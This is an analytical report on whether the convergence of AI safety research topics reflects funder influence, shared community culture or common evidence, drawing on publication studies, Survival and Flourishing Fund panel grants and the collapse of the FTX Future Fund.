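| Same community, same funder | Redwood Research, Truthful AI | Favoured topics | Favoured topics | Favoured topics |
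| Same community, another funder | Company safety teams, Future of Life Institute grantees | Their own funder's topics | Favoured topics | Favoured topics |
| Another community, same funder | University grantees | Favoured topics | Their own discipline's topics | Favoured topics |
| Another community, another funder | Government programmes, Chinese laboratories | Other topics | Other topics | Favoured topics |

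Funder influence, shared culture and common evidence all make the same prediction about nonprofits like Redwood, so studying these nonprofits can't show which explanation is right. Company teams and university grantees make it possible to separate the effect of funding from that of culture, and governments and Chinese laboratories provide the best test of whether common evidence explains the convergence.

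Selection complicates the comparison. A professor may have won a grant because they already studied interpretability, and a community member who dislikes the favoured topics may look for another donor. An investigator therefore also needs to know what people studied before they had their current funder.

### What the groups worked on in 2025 and 2026

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the most useful public guide to who funds which agenda, and lists funders for most of the topics it covers. Arb spent only about two hours on each entry, and Coefficient paid for the work. The funder lists have gaps. For developmental interpretability, for example, Arb names Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds but not Coefficient, which had begun funding Timaeus by then.

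Truthful AI belongs in the top row. Its leader, Owain Evans, helped write Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, and its researchers helped start work on "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour comes to behave badly in general. Arb Research puts Coefficient's support for this topic at more than $1 million. But one of the 17 outputs listed in Arb's entry is a study by OpenAI staff, who did not need a Coefficient grant. Philanthropic funding may have helped the first researchers, and the result was then surprising enough to attract others.

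Company teams work on several other favoured topics. Arb reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have people working on control, as do Redwood and the UK AI Security Institute. Arb lists only the three companies as funders of research on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. This counts against the idea that philanthropic grants alone keep researchers on these topics.

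Companies also have their own priorities. Arb estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by further training. It estimates that 100 to 200 work on reverse-engineering neural networks and 5 to 50 on control. Iterative alignment also makes a product more useful, so the largest company agenda is roughly what funder influence would predict if the employer counts as the funder.

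In 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from sparse autoencoders and gave the tool lower priority. Open Philanthropy's call for proposals that year had asked for alternatives to the same tool. DeepMind pays its own researchers, so disappointing experiments explain the team's decision better than the hope of a grant does. If Open Philanthropy's grantees also stopped using sparse autoencoders, they may have done so for the same reason.

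The Future of Life Institute has a separate endowment, but the comparison is weakened because it funds some of the same work as Coefficient. Arb names both as funders of assistance games, in which researchers model how an AI system can learn what a person wants. Both are also listed as funders of Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would make predictions without pursuing goals of its own. Steve Byrnes is a clearer case. He writes on the same forums as many other safety researchers but studies which brain circuits produce human social instincts, hoping to build something similar into AI. Arb lists the Astera Institute as the only funder of this agenda and estimates that one to five people work on it. So a researcher can belong to the community without working on its favoured topics, though this case shows only that one person found a donor for an unusual idea.

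Two university researchers, David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov, won interpretability grants after the 2021 call and were still prominent in the field in 2025. Both had studied related questions before the call, so their continued work doesn't show that the grants caused their interest. Other funders also support some of the academic topics that Coefficient funds. For example, Arb lists the MacArthur Foundation and the British and Canadian safety institutes alongside Coefficient as funders of "unlearning", in which researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

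Governments have chosen much the same subjects as philanthropic funders. Examples are the American programme AI Forge and the work on "guaranteed-safe AI" supported by ARIA, a British government research agency. Researchers in that field want to prove that a system's outputs meet a formal specification. These choices are evidence that funders without a philanthropist's preferences can reach the same topics, but the evidence would be stronger if people with no ties to the AI safety community had designed the programmes.

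There is much less evidence on China. Arb found that Chinese companies often made little attempt at safety, even at ordinary measures such as stopping a model from answering harmful requests. They also usually released a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, as soon as training ended, which let anyone run or modify the model. These companies could read the same papers as Anthropic and DeepMind, so having the same evidence was not enough to make them copy Western safety teams. Their priorities may have had more to do with competition and a shortage of computing power that Arb describes as severe. Academics are a fairer comparison, but while Arb reports that safety research in Chinese universities is growing, it does not break that research down by topic.

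### What publication counts add

These examples cover only groups that somebody thought worth listing. Publication studies cover thousands of papers, and several appeared in 2025 and 2026.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black people. They analysed 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a minor topic, leaving 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5 per cent to 6.4 per cent. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named a Black community.

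The mix of topics within safety also changed. The paper counts in this table are approximate, calculated from the shares.

| Topics | Share of safety papers, 2020 | Share of safety papers, 2025 | Papers, 2020 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 32.5% | 19 and 417 |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% | 60% | 6 and 770 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 0.6% | 6 and 8 |

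The number of agent foundations papers hardly changed, but their share fell because the rest of the field grew enormously. The fall therefore doesn't show that an agenda the main funder disliked disappeared. With only 34 safety papers in 2020, a single paper could also move a topic's share by three percentage points, and Silva and Oduro mark the early shares as unstable.

Interpretability's share also fell, although Open Philanthropy had favoured it since 2021. The fastest growth was in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), safeguards and training methods for alignment. Silva and Oduro link this growth to the spread of chat models. This pattern fits an explanation based on shared evidence and tools better than one based on a funder's preferences. Still, the number of interpretability papers grew about 22-fold, and we can't tell from these shares how many there would have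 been without the grants.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship ties stayed within safety or within ethics. To check that this was not chance, they shuffled the authors' labels many times and recalculated. In the real network, 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were linked by five or fewer co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random. They also emphasise that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps. That finding is weaker than it sounds, because a few busy authors connect most people in any network of this shape, and the figure was 52.9 per cent even with random labels.

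This separation would let each side develop its own habits, as the shared-culture explanation requires, but it would also arise if separate funders supported separate teams. Roytburg and Miller mention "funding streams" among the institutions that sustain the divide, but they had no data on funding. Their network also leaves out the 78 per cent of authors who had only one paper in the collection. Many of these are probably newcomers, whose choice of topic is most likely to be affected by a first grant or a training course.

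Other researchers dispute that AI safety has converged as much as its reputation suggests. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make an otherwise accurate model fail. Many others covered monitoring, safe exploration by learning agents, or deliberate attacks. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that this work continues a long engineering tradition, like safety research in aviation and medicine, and that doing it does not require sharing the community's concern about extinction.

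Their point matters for the comparison because these engineers could fill the bottom row of the table. But the variety they found depends on how broadly they defined safety. They searched for papers about AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and robustness is a much older and broader subject than preventing AI catastrophe. Silva and Oduro put most such work under reliability. When they matched their collection with Roytburg and Miller's, only 27.3 per cent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety met Silva and Oduro's definition. Anyone who defines safety by the community's favourite problems will find convergence partly because that definition excludes people who work on other problems.

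The search for *AI Safety for Everyone* also ended on 1 November 2023. Silva and Oduro counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025, so the search missed most of the recent growth. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, a follow-up by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), covers 3,555 papers up to July 2025, about half on safety and half on ethics. A language model rated how much each paper engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two fields' ideas, and 95.4 per cent scored too low on both to count as engaging. The ratings involved a good deal of judgment, and the researchers' own scores for a sample at first agreed only modestly with the model's. The researchers revised some of their scores after reading the model's explanations.

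*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while the universities did almost all the research on bias. Strauss and colleagues attribute the difference to both commercial incentives and an ideology of existential risk. The first is a form of funder influence and the second a form of shared culture, but the data can't separate them, because a researcher at Anthropic, for example, may be subject to both.

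### What the studies leave out

None of the five studies recorded who paid for each paper:

| Study | How it sorts papers or people | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | Safety and ethics keywords; co-authors | Preprints; authors with one paper |
| Silva and Oduro | Topic, method and type of evidence | Workshops, journals, preprints and company reports |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, first review | Type of risk; affiliation | Forum posts; most preprints; work after November 2023 |
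| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, follow-up | Engagement with the other field | Safety preprints from outside 35 chosen laboratories and researchers |
| Strauss and colleagues | Company or university | Nonprofits and government institutes, unless they share a paper with one of the eleven |

A researcher's affiliation is a poor guide to who funds them. For example, a Berkeley professor with a Coefficient grant and a colleague funded by the National Science Foundation both count as academics in Strauss and colleagues' data.

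Philanthropic funding also seems especially likely to produce the kinds of work that conference counts miss. Silva and Oduro found two papers mainly about control in six years of conferences, while Arb Research lists 22 outputs on control for 2025 alone, including forum posts. Silva and Oduro found 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, while *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), the website that accompanies Arb's review, lists 34 papers on capability evaluations, 13 on autonomy and 6 on weapons of mass destruction. The categories differ, and a conference paper on control might count as monitoring or safeguards. But the gap is still large enough to matter, especially since Open Philanthropy starred control evaluations in its 2025 call. Similarly, agent foundations papers could become rarer at conferences while activity stays steady on the Alignment Forum, where much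 of that work appears.

The follow-up by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh adds preprints but introduces a different bias, because they took their 35 laboratories and researchers from earlier surveys of the field, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. People well known within the community are therefore more likely to be in the sample than outsiders working on similar problems.

### Adding funders to the data

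Funding acknowledgements could supply much of the missing information. Strauss and colleagues thank the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation on the first page of their paper. Web of Science, one of the two databases that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched, indexes these acknowledgements for many journal articles. For conference papers, an investigator would need the final full text, because authors usually remove acknowledgements from versions submitted for anonymous review. Silva and Oduro gave their model only titles and abstracts, so it could not have found the acknowledgements.

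Some acknowledgements name only an intermediary. Silva did much of the work for *Whose Safety?* during a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics, so a reader looking for the original donor would have to find out who funds the fellowship. Staff at a nonprofit may thank nobody, because a general grant to their employer pays their salaries. The investigator should therefore match authors' employers and fellowships with public grant records, note free computing time, and date each source of money. If an acknowledgement is missing, the investigator should record the funding as unknown, because recording it as none would put many grantees in the wrong group.

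The data would also need a measure of community that does not depend on topic. Attendance at a training programme or posts on LessWrong before a person's first grant would be better than keywords in later papers. With both pieces of information, an investigator could calculate the share of each group's papers on favoured topics. Suppose the results were as follows:

| | Coefficient's money | Other money |
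|---|---|---|
| Inside the community | 70% | 60% |
| Outside the community | 40% | 30% |

The difference between funders is 10 percentage points in each row, and the difference between communities is 30 points in each column. These figures don't establish that culture matters three times as much as money, because a funder can also pay to train people whose research it doesn't fund. Suppose half the people in the 60 per cent group had learned their methods on courses that Coefficient paid for, and the courses had raised those people's share by 20 points. Without the courses, the group's share would have been 50 per cent. The difference between funders among community members would then be 20 points instead of 10, and the difference between communities among people with other funding would be 20 points instead of 30.

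### How separate the groups are

Such overlap is common in practice. Company safety teams include alumni of MATS, which Coefficient has funded. Arb lists Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, among the people working on safety at Anthropic.

Government programmes have similar connections. Schmidt Sciences and several AI companies help fund the British institute's alignment fund, and Irving left the institute for Resolution, which Coefficient funds. Christiano became head of safety at the institute's American counterpart. ARIA, Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund all fund work on guaranteed-safe AI. AI Forge may be a cleaner comparison because a defence agency and a science agency run it. However, its list of topics is good evidence of independent agreement only if the officials did not get it from advisers in the community.

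The overlap extends beyond individual careers. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), a sociology conference paper, describes researchers with mixed credentials who link universities and companies. It presents AI safety as a "trading zone" between universities, companies, nonprofits and governments. In a field like that, an idea can move from a Coefficient grantee to a government official through one joint paper, and an investigator who compared the two would mistake their shared view for independent agreement.

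Chinese researchers also take part in international efforts to set priorities. Silva and Oduro based their list of safety topics on recommendations from Anthropic and on the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities. Its authors include Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood. If Chinese universities now publish more on those topics, their researchers may have reached the same conclusions independently or together with Western colleagues. Papers from before such meetings would be more informative. Conference records include affiliations, so someone could separate the Chinese papers in Silva and Oduro's collection and check whether their topics changed at the same time as everyone else's.

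Researchers in all four groups also depend on the companies' models. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies can see most records of how people use their systems and what goes wrong. Outsiders can send questions to a model, or download one whose weights are public and examine its internal workings. The methods in Silva and Oduro's safety papers fit this pattern. Researchers design attacks in about 21 per cent of the papers, analyse the inside of a model in 38 per cent, and use evidence from deployed systems in less than 1 per cent.

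But access can't be the whole reason. Ethics researchers face the same restrictions, yet 4.8 per cent of their papers use evidence from deployed systems, about six times the share in safety. Nearly 10 per cent of ethics papers use data from human participants, compared with 1.1 per cent in safety. Researchers don't need a company's permission to interview people affected by its product. Safety researchers could do more of this work with the access they have, so their training or their idea of what counts as a safety problem must also matter.

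Company jobs influence research agendas in the same direction as access does. Strauss and colleagues note that academics constantly move to company laboratories and back, and many of the openings seem to be in iterative alignment, judging by Arb's figure of more than 500 people working on it. A doctoral student on a government scholarship, with no friends in effective altruism, still has good reason to learn the methods that Anthropic or DeepMind is hiring for. Many of Coefficient's grantees have the same reason, so their agendas could come to resemble the student's even if neither Coefficient nor the community had influenced the grantees or the student.

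## Grant decisions as evidence: same applicants, different evaluators and funders

Company staff, professors and government officials differ in many ways besides their funders and friends, so comparing them makes it hard to isolate the effect of either. Grant rounds allow a closer comparison. If several evaluators judge the same applications for the same donor, differences between applicants can't explain why the evaluators disagree. Most funders keep these judgments private, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises Tallinn's giving, publishes some of them.

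### How SFF turns opinions into grants

Applicants normally need a smaller, faster award, called a Speculation Grant, before a round's evaluators will consider them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says more than 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. About 40 people can approve these awards, according to Manifund. Tallinn or an SFF adviser picks these people, who weigh Tallinn's published priorities alongside their own judgment. The funder's preferences therefore affect which applicants reach the main evaluation.

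SFF calls its main evaluators recommenders. Each recommender states how much one more dollar for an applicant would be worth, and how that value changes as the applicant gets more. Suppose a recommender called Ann values the first dollar for applicant P at 10 and the first dollar for applicant Q at 6, and both values fall by 2 with every $100,000 the applicant receives. If Ann had $400,000 to give away, she would give P $300,000 and Q $100,000. Another dollar to either applicant would then be worth 4 to her, so she would gain nothing by moving money between them.

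The funder makes similar judgments about the recommenders, stating how much he values letting each one direct another dollar. A simulation then calculates the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes an algorithm in which recommenders take turns giving money to whatever they value most at that point. Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their numbers during the round, and the funder can adjust the amounts at the end.

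Because recommenders take turns, each one's grants depend on what the others have already given. If someone else had already given P $200,000, Ann would split her $400,000 evenly between P and Q. If P already had $500,000, she would give it nothing, although she rates it more highly than Q. A zero in SFF's tables can therefore mean either that a recommender thought little of an applicant or that others had already given it enough.

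### One donor and three panels

Tallinn was the only funder in 2025, and twelve recommenders served on three panels. Six sat on the Main panel, three on the Freedom panel, which looked for ways to stop AI from concentrating power, and three on the Fairness panel, which looked for ways AI could help disadvantaged people. All twelve could evaluate every eligible application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) attributes $14.97 million to Main, $13.99 million to Freedom and $1.8 million to Fairness. It attributes another $3.58 million to a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator that averages the values of the twelve recommenders.

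The table shows seven of the applicants. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies policy, SecureDNA screens orders for synthetic DNA, and Palisade Research demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI systems.

| Applicant | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
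| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| FAR.AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |
| Palisade Research | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 | $216,000 |
| Angelina Wang's lab at Cornell | $0 | $0 | $170,000 | $0 |

Freedom gave MIRI 34 times as much as Main did. Two of the Main recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI and may have stood aside when the panel considered it. Their standing aside would probably not explain the whole difference, because Main gave MIRI nothing in 2024, when neither of them was among the named recommenders, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

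The Freedom panel's strong support for MIRI was also new. Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz sat on the panel in both years, so their outlook can't easily explain why MIRI's share of its money rose from under 2 per cent to 11 per cent. A new matching scheme may have contributed. MIRI's 2025 award included a $1,392,000 pledge to match outside donations dollar for dollar, and SFF's algorithm favoured applicants who accepted such terms. But that advantage applied with every panel, so it can't explain why Freedom and Main differed.

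Main gave GovAI nothing, which is hard to interpret because GovAI's allocation under the synthetic mean was $431,000. All twelve recommenders may have mildly approved of GovAI, or the three on the Fairness panel may have liked it enough to pull up the average. If Main's recommenders wanted it funded, they could have left the funding to others, as Ann did with P.

A tally of the whole table is more reliable than these cases. The Fairness panel funded 21 applicants, nine of which got nothing from Main. Those nine received $1,230,000 of the panel's $1,796,000, or 68 per cent. Freedom looks much closer to Main by this measure, since 19 per cent of its money ($2.60 million) went to applicants that got nothing from Main. But MIRI counts as agreement under this measure because Main gave it $46,000, so the next table adds a second cut-off at $50,000.

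| Panel and year | Share of its money to applicants that got nothing from Main | Share to applicants that got less than $50,000 from Main |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, 2024 | 93% | 94% |
| Fairness, 2025 | 68% | 70% |
| Freedom, 2024 | 55% | 77% |
| Freedom, 2025 | 19% | 64% |

With the higher cut-off, Freedom and Fairness differed from Main by similar amounts in 2025. The panels can also be compared without a cut-off by scaling each panel's grants to total $100. Main and Freedom would then give $32 to the same applicants, Main and Fairness $10, and Freedom and Fairness $7.

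Different panels judging the same applicants for the same donor mostly funded different organisations. If the facts about AI were enough to settle what deserves funding, we would expect more agreement among twelve people who read the same applications in the same year. This counts against common evidence as a full explanation of who gets grants. It does not distinguish selection from shared culture, since both predict this result.

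### Why the panels may look further apart than they are

SFF did not assign recommenders to panels at random. It created the two special panels in 2024, each to back a value it thought a single panel might neglect, and chose reviewers who "specifically espouse that value" (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *Freedom and Fairness Tracks*, 2026). The 2025 Fairness panel included Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár, who had argued in *AI Safety for Everyone* that the field is broader than concern about extinction. They might have chosen differently on a panel with another purpose, so the difference between the panels' choices reflects both the recommenders' outlooks and their instructions.

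All three panels saw the same pool of applicants, but the panels also affected who applied. SFF hoped that the special panels would attract strong proponents of fairness and freedom. A university lab that applied because there was a Fairness panel would appeal to that panel more than to the Main panel.

Some evidence indicates that the panels were less divided than their names suggest. SFF acknowledges that recommenders crossed panel boundaries substantially in 2025. Applicants could flag their proposals for fairness, freedom, both or neither. Those that flagged only fairness received $3.6 million, twice the Fairness panel's total spending, so at least half of that money came from Main, Freedom or the synthetic mean. The Freedom panel gave at least $2.17 million to applicants that had not flagged freedom.

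SFF also designed the process to favour projects that excite at least one recommender. Recommenders on a panel may therefore agree that many applicants are worthy and still spend most of their money on different favourites. To judge whether $32 in $100 is low, an investigator would want to know how much two halves of the Main panel agree with each other. SFF gives totals for whole panels, but recommenders are free to publish their own numbers, and if a few did, those numbers could provide this comparison.

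Even a large difference between panels would show only who got money, not what anyone then studied. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts about $29 million of the round's $34.33 million as spending on AI. Much of that paid for policy work, journalism or events. Nearly all the awards are for general support, so we can't tell, for example, which of MIRI's activities the Freedom panel wanted to fund.

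Panels that favour different organisations can also give similar support to a research agenda. Seven awards in 2025 funded mathematical theory in or near agent foundations. They went to the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, the Eisenstat Research Program, two projects of the Agent Foundations Field Network, and three individual researchers. The Main panel gave these seven $634,000 and the Freedom panel gave them $691,000, or between 4 and 5 per cent of each panel's money. The Fairness panel gave them nothing, but a similar share of its small budget would have been only about $80,000.

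### Who decided how much each panel could spend

The panels had the same donor but different amounts of money. SFF had expected Freedom and Fairness to distribute $2 million to $4 million each in 2025, but Freedom ended up with several times that and Fairness with slightly less than $2 million. The next table shows the totals for three rounds.

| Round | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean |
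|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $11.78M | $3.29M | $2.26M | $1.69M |
| 2025 | $14.97M | $13.99M | $1.80M | $3.58M |
| 2026 | $13.49M | $31.22M | $8.02M | $10.40M |

Freedom's share of the money that the three panels directed rose from 19 per cent to 45 per cent and then to 59 per cent. One likely reason is the funder's choices about which recommenders to trust, since these determine how much money each can direct. Applicants' needs and the final adjustments matter too, and the totals don't separate these causes. But the panels' decisions are not independent of the funder, because a donor can favour an agenda without reading any applications by deferring to people who like it.

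### Two donors and the same evaluators

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) main round in 2026 had two funders, Tallinn and Moskovitz. Manifund calls it the first round with more than one funder, although Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute had shared six recommenders in 2023. SFF's published grant list shows what each donor gave to each recipient. Tallinn's awards total $34.10 million and Moskovitz's total $29.03 million, including matching pledges.

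Tallinn contributed to all 115 grants and Moskovitz to 70. Tallinn gave $15.04 million, or 44 per cent of his money, to the other 45. No grant came from Moskovitz alone, but the process may explain that. Applicants normally enter with a Speculation Grant, and in earlier rounds those grants counted as Tallinn's money. Tallinn gave less than $40,000 to 21 of the shared grants, while Moskovitz gave those 21 a total of $6.38 million, 22 per cent of his money.

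| Recipient | Tallinn | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|
| Oath Technologies | $2,732,000 | $243,000 |
| METR | $2,201,000 | $0 |
| Atlas Computing | $2,049,000 | $727,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $1,079,000 | $3,000 |
| Timaeus | $685,000 | $144,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $671,000 | $3,011,000 |
| Palisade Research | $482,000 | $1,360,000 |
| Dovetail | $19,000 | $1,000,000 |

If each donor had given $100 in the same proportions as their actual grants, $32 would have gone to the same recipients. That happens to match the figure for Main and Freedom in 2025, but it doesn't mean donors and evaluators matter equally. The donors could have differed just because they trusted different recommenders. Suppose there are two recommenders, Ann, who would give everything to P, and Ben, who would give everything to Q. If one donor lets Ann direct 80 per cent of his money and Ben the rest,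 and another does the reverse, they will make very different grants even if neither has an opinion about P or Q.

Some of the gaps may also exist because one donor had already met an organisation's funding needs. Dovetail may have had little use for more money from Tallinn once Moskovitz had given it $1 million. This explains METR's case less well, because $1,426,000 of Tallinn's award was a pledge to match other donors' money, so METR still had room for more. But Moskovitz also gives through Coefficient Giving, and a zero from him at SFF might mean that he preferred to support an organisation through Coefficient or that the organisation did not want his money.

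Moskovitz gives through both Coefficient and SFF, so we can also compare different evaluators with the same donor. Coefficient's 2025 call for proposals set a high bar for foundational research on agency. A year later, Moskovitz gave $1.6 million through SFF's recommenders to three groups that do such research: Dovetail, the Eisenstat Research Program and the Agent Foundations Field Network. Tallinn gave the same three groups $121,000. So Coefficient's reluctance to support this agenda probably didn't come from a fixed preference of Moskovitz's.

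This evidence is only suggestive, as Moskovitz may have joined SFF precisely to support work that Coefficient overlooked. The amount, $1.6 million, is also about 1 per cent of what Coefficient gave for technical safety research in 2025. But it could pay a noticeable share of the researchers in a small field like agent foundations. A change of evaluators can therefore matter a great deal to a minority agenda without much affecting total funding for AI safety.

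The published list also reflects decisions by people other than the donors and recommenders. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, did not go ahead with some applications that recommenders had wanted to fund. It also asked a panel of outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Manifund names four of the panel's nine members, and three of them, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, received grants in the same round. SFF later withdrew one recommendation because of the researcher's public statements. An investigator would therefore need the recommenders' original numbers as well as the final grants.

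### Applicants just above and just below the line

To find out whether grants change research, an investigator has to follow applicants after the decision. A funder's records would show who narrowly won or missed a grant. If their scores were almost the same, the two groups should be similar in ability and interests, so a later difference in what they study would probably be due to the grant. Myers used the same idea to estimate what NIH grants produced.

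An investigator could record whether each applicant is working on topic X two years later. Applicants who have left research should count as not working on X, because excluding them would hide one effect of rejection. The investigator should also count them separately to help distinguish selection, in which rejected applicants leave research, from steering, in which they change topic.

A study like this needs a lot of applicants. With *n* on each side of the line and a share *p* working on X, the smallest difference it could reliably detect is about

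2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The smallest difference between two groups of applicants that a study can reliably detect is about 2.8 times the typical error in that difference. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84, which gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If half the applicants work on a given topic, the smallest detectable difference with 60 applicants in each group is 2.8 × √(0.5/60) = 0.26, or 26 percentage points. With 400 in each group, it is 2.8 × √(0.5/400) = 0.10, or 10 points. The smaller study could easily miss the effect of a grant programme that changed the topic of one applicant in five.

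SFF made 115 grants in 2026. Even if half were close calls, finding 400 narrow winners would take about seven rounds of that size. By then popular topics would have changed, and many applicants would have applied more than once. Several funders could pool their records, but only if they agreed on how to classify topics.

Money from other donors makes a grant's effect even harder to detect. Suppose a grant raises the chance of working on X by 20 percentage points, which a study could detect with 98 applicants in each group. If half of those who narrowly miss the grant get equivalent funding elsewhere, the difference between the groups shrinks to 10 points, and the study needs 392 in each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) encourages such funding, for good reasons. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn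 had funded so that other donors could act on them.

SFF's method is also awkward for this test because SFF decides how much to give each applicant, so those just above the funding cutoff often get very little. In 2025, the Fairness panel gave one applicant $1,000 and another $4,000. Comparing them with applicants that got nothing would reveal little about the effect of a grant large enough to pay a salary. A funder that accepts or rejects whole proposals would allow a better comparison, as long as its staff did not move their favourites above the cutoff after seeing the scores.

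### Differences between evaluators as a lottery

If a funder assigned applications to evaluators at random, chance would determine whether an applicant got a generous or a strict evaluator. Suppose the generous evaluators fund 50 per cent of their applicants and the strict ones 30 per cent. Two years later, 60 per cent of the applicants who had a generous evaluator are working on X, compared with 56 per cent of those who had a strict one. For every 100 applicants, 20 extra grants led to four extra people working on X, so a grant raised the chance of working on X by 20 percentage points (4 ÷ 20).

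This design uses every applicant, including those far from the funding line. But detecting the 4-point difference between the groups would take about 2,400 applicants in each. With 400 in each, the smallest detectable difference is still 10 points, which corresponds to an effect of 50 points per grant (10 divided by 0.2). The test would be more powerful if the evaluators differed more in generosity.

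The calculation also assumes that evaluators differ only in how strict they are, so that anyone a strict evaluator funds would also get money from a generous one. SFF's panels violate this assumption. The Freedom panel had nearly eight times as much money as the Fairness panel in 2025, but GovAI did far better with Fairness. A study of panels like these would have to compare evaluators with different tastes instead, for example by assigning some applicants to evaluators who prefer theory and others to evaluators who prefer experiments. The evaluators also couldn't advise applicants, who might change their plans because of the advice rather than the grant.

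Every SFF recommender can look at every application, so applications aren't assigned to evaluators at random. The closest SFF comes to that is replacing recommenders between rounds. None of the recommenders it named for Main in 2024 were named again in 2025, and the panel's grants to SecureDNA rose from $100,000 to $1,423,000 while those to Timaeus fell from $343,000 to $80,000. The new recommenders may have been less keen on Timaeus's research, or they may have thought it no longer needed their help because it had received its first money from Coefficient in the meantime.

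Lightcone Commons, a platform Lightcone Infrastructure launched in 2026, could produce more data of this kind. It uses a process similar to SFF's, in which several donors can draw on the same evaluators. But donors can see where each evaluator would send their money before committing any. Evaluators earn 2 per cent of the money donors let them direct, which gives them a financial reason to favour what donors favour. The evaluators also overlap with SFF's, since they include Soares and Mowshowitz, who judged SFF applications in 2025.

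### Proposals that change before anyone applies

Neither design can detect all the influence a funder has on what applicants propose. SFF publishes Tallinn's priorities and the aims of its special panels before the deadline, so applicants can tailor their plans to them, as they could with Coefficient's calls.

Suppose 800 people apply for a grant, with 400 just above the funding cutoff and 400 just below it. Before the call, 45 per cent of each group planned to work on X, and another 30 per cent switched to X after reading what the funder wanted. If everyone then carries out their plan, with or without the grant, 75 per cent of each group will work on X. Comparing the two groups will show no effect, although the call changed the plans of 240 people. The comparison would detect some of that change only if rejected applicants went back to their old topics. Assigning evaluators at random has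 the same weakness, because applicants tailor their proposals before the evaluators are assigned.

The designs also miss people who never apply. A researcher who sees that a funder sets a high bar for agent foundations may take a job at a company instead of applying.

Comparing the applications one person sends to different funders would give some idea of how much applicants tailor their proposals. Lightcone Commons describes applicants approaching dozens of funders and reworking each application to fit what that funder will understand. If only the description changes, the versions should propose the same experiments and staff. If the experiments change too, the funder's preferences have probably affected the research plan. An investigator would still need something written before the call for proposals, such as an old project plan or fellowship application, to know which version was closest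 to the researcher's original aim.

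## Sudden gains and losses of funding

Researchers who shape their plans to suit a funder have no reason to keep doing so once that funder has gone. A sudden loss of money could reveal what they would study otherwise, and a sudden gain could reveal what else they would take up. AI safety has had two large losses since 2022, followed by a much larger gain. These three events, however, had causes and side effects that could have changed research agendas on their own, whereas Azoulay and colleagues could compare hundreds of scientists' deaths whose dates had little to do with the state of a field.

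### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of effective altruism's best-known donors. In February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund. The fund planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year and had awarded $160 million by 1 September, Fortune (2022) reported. On 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy. The American Bankruptcy Institute notes that the fund's team resigned the same day and warned grantees that the fund would probably not honour its commitments. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

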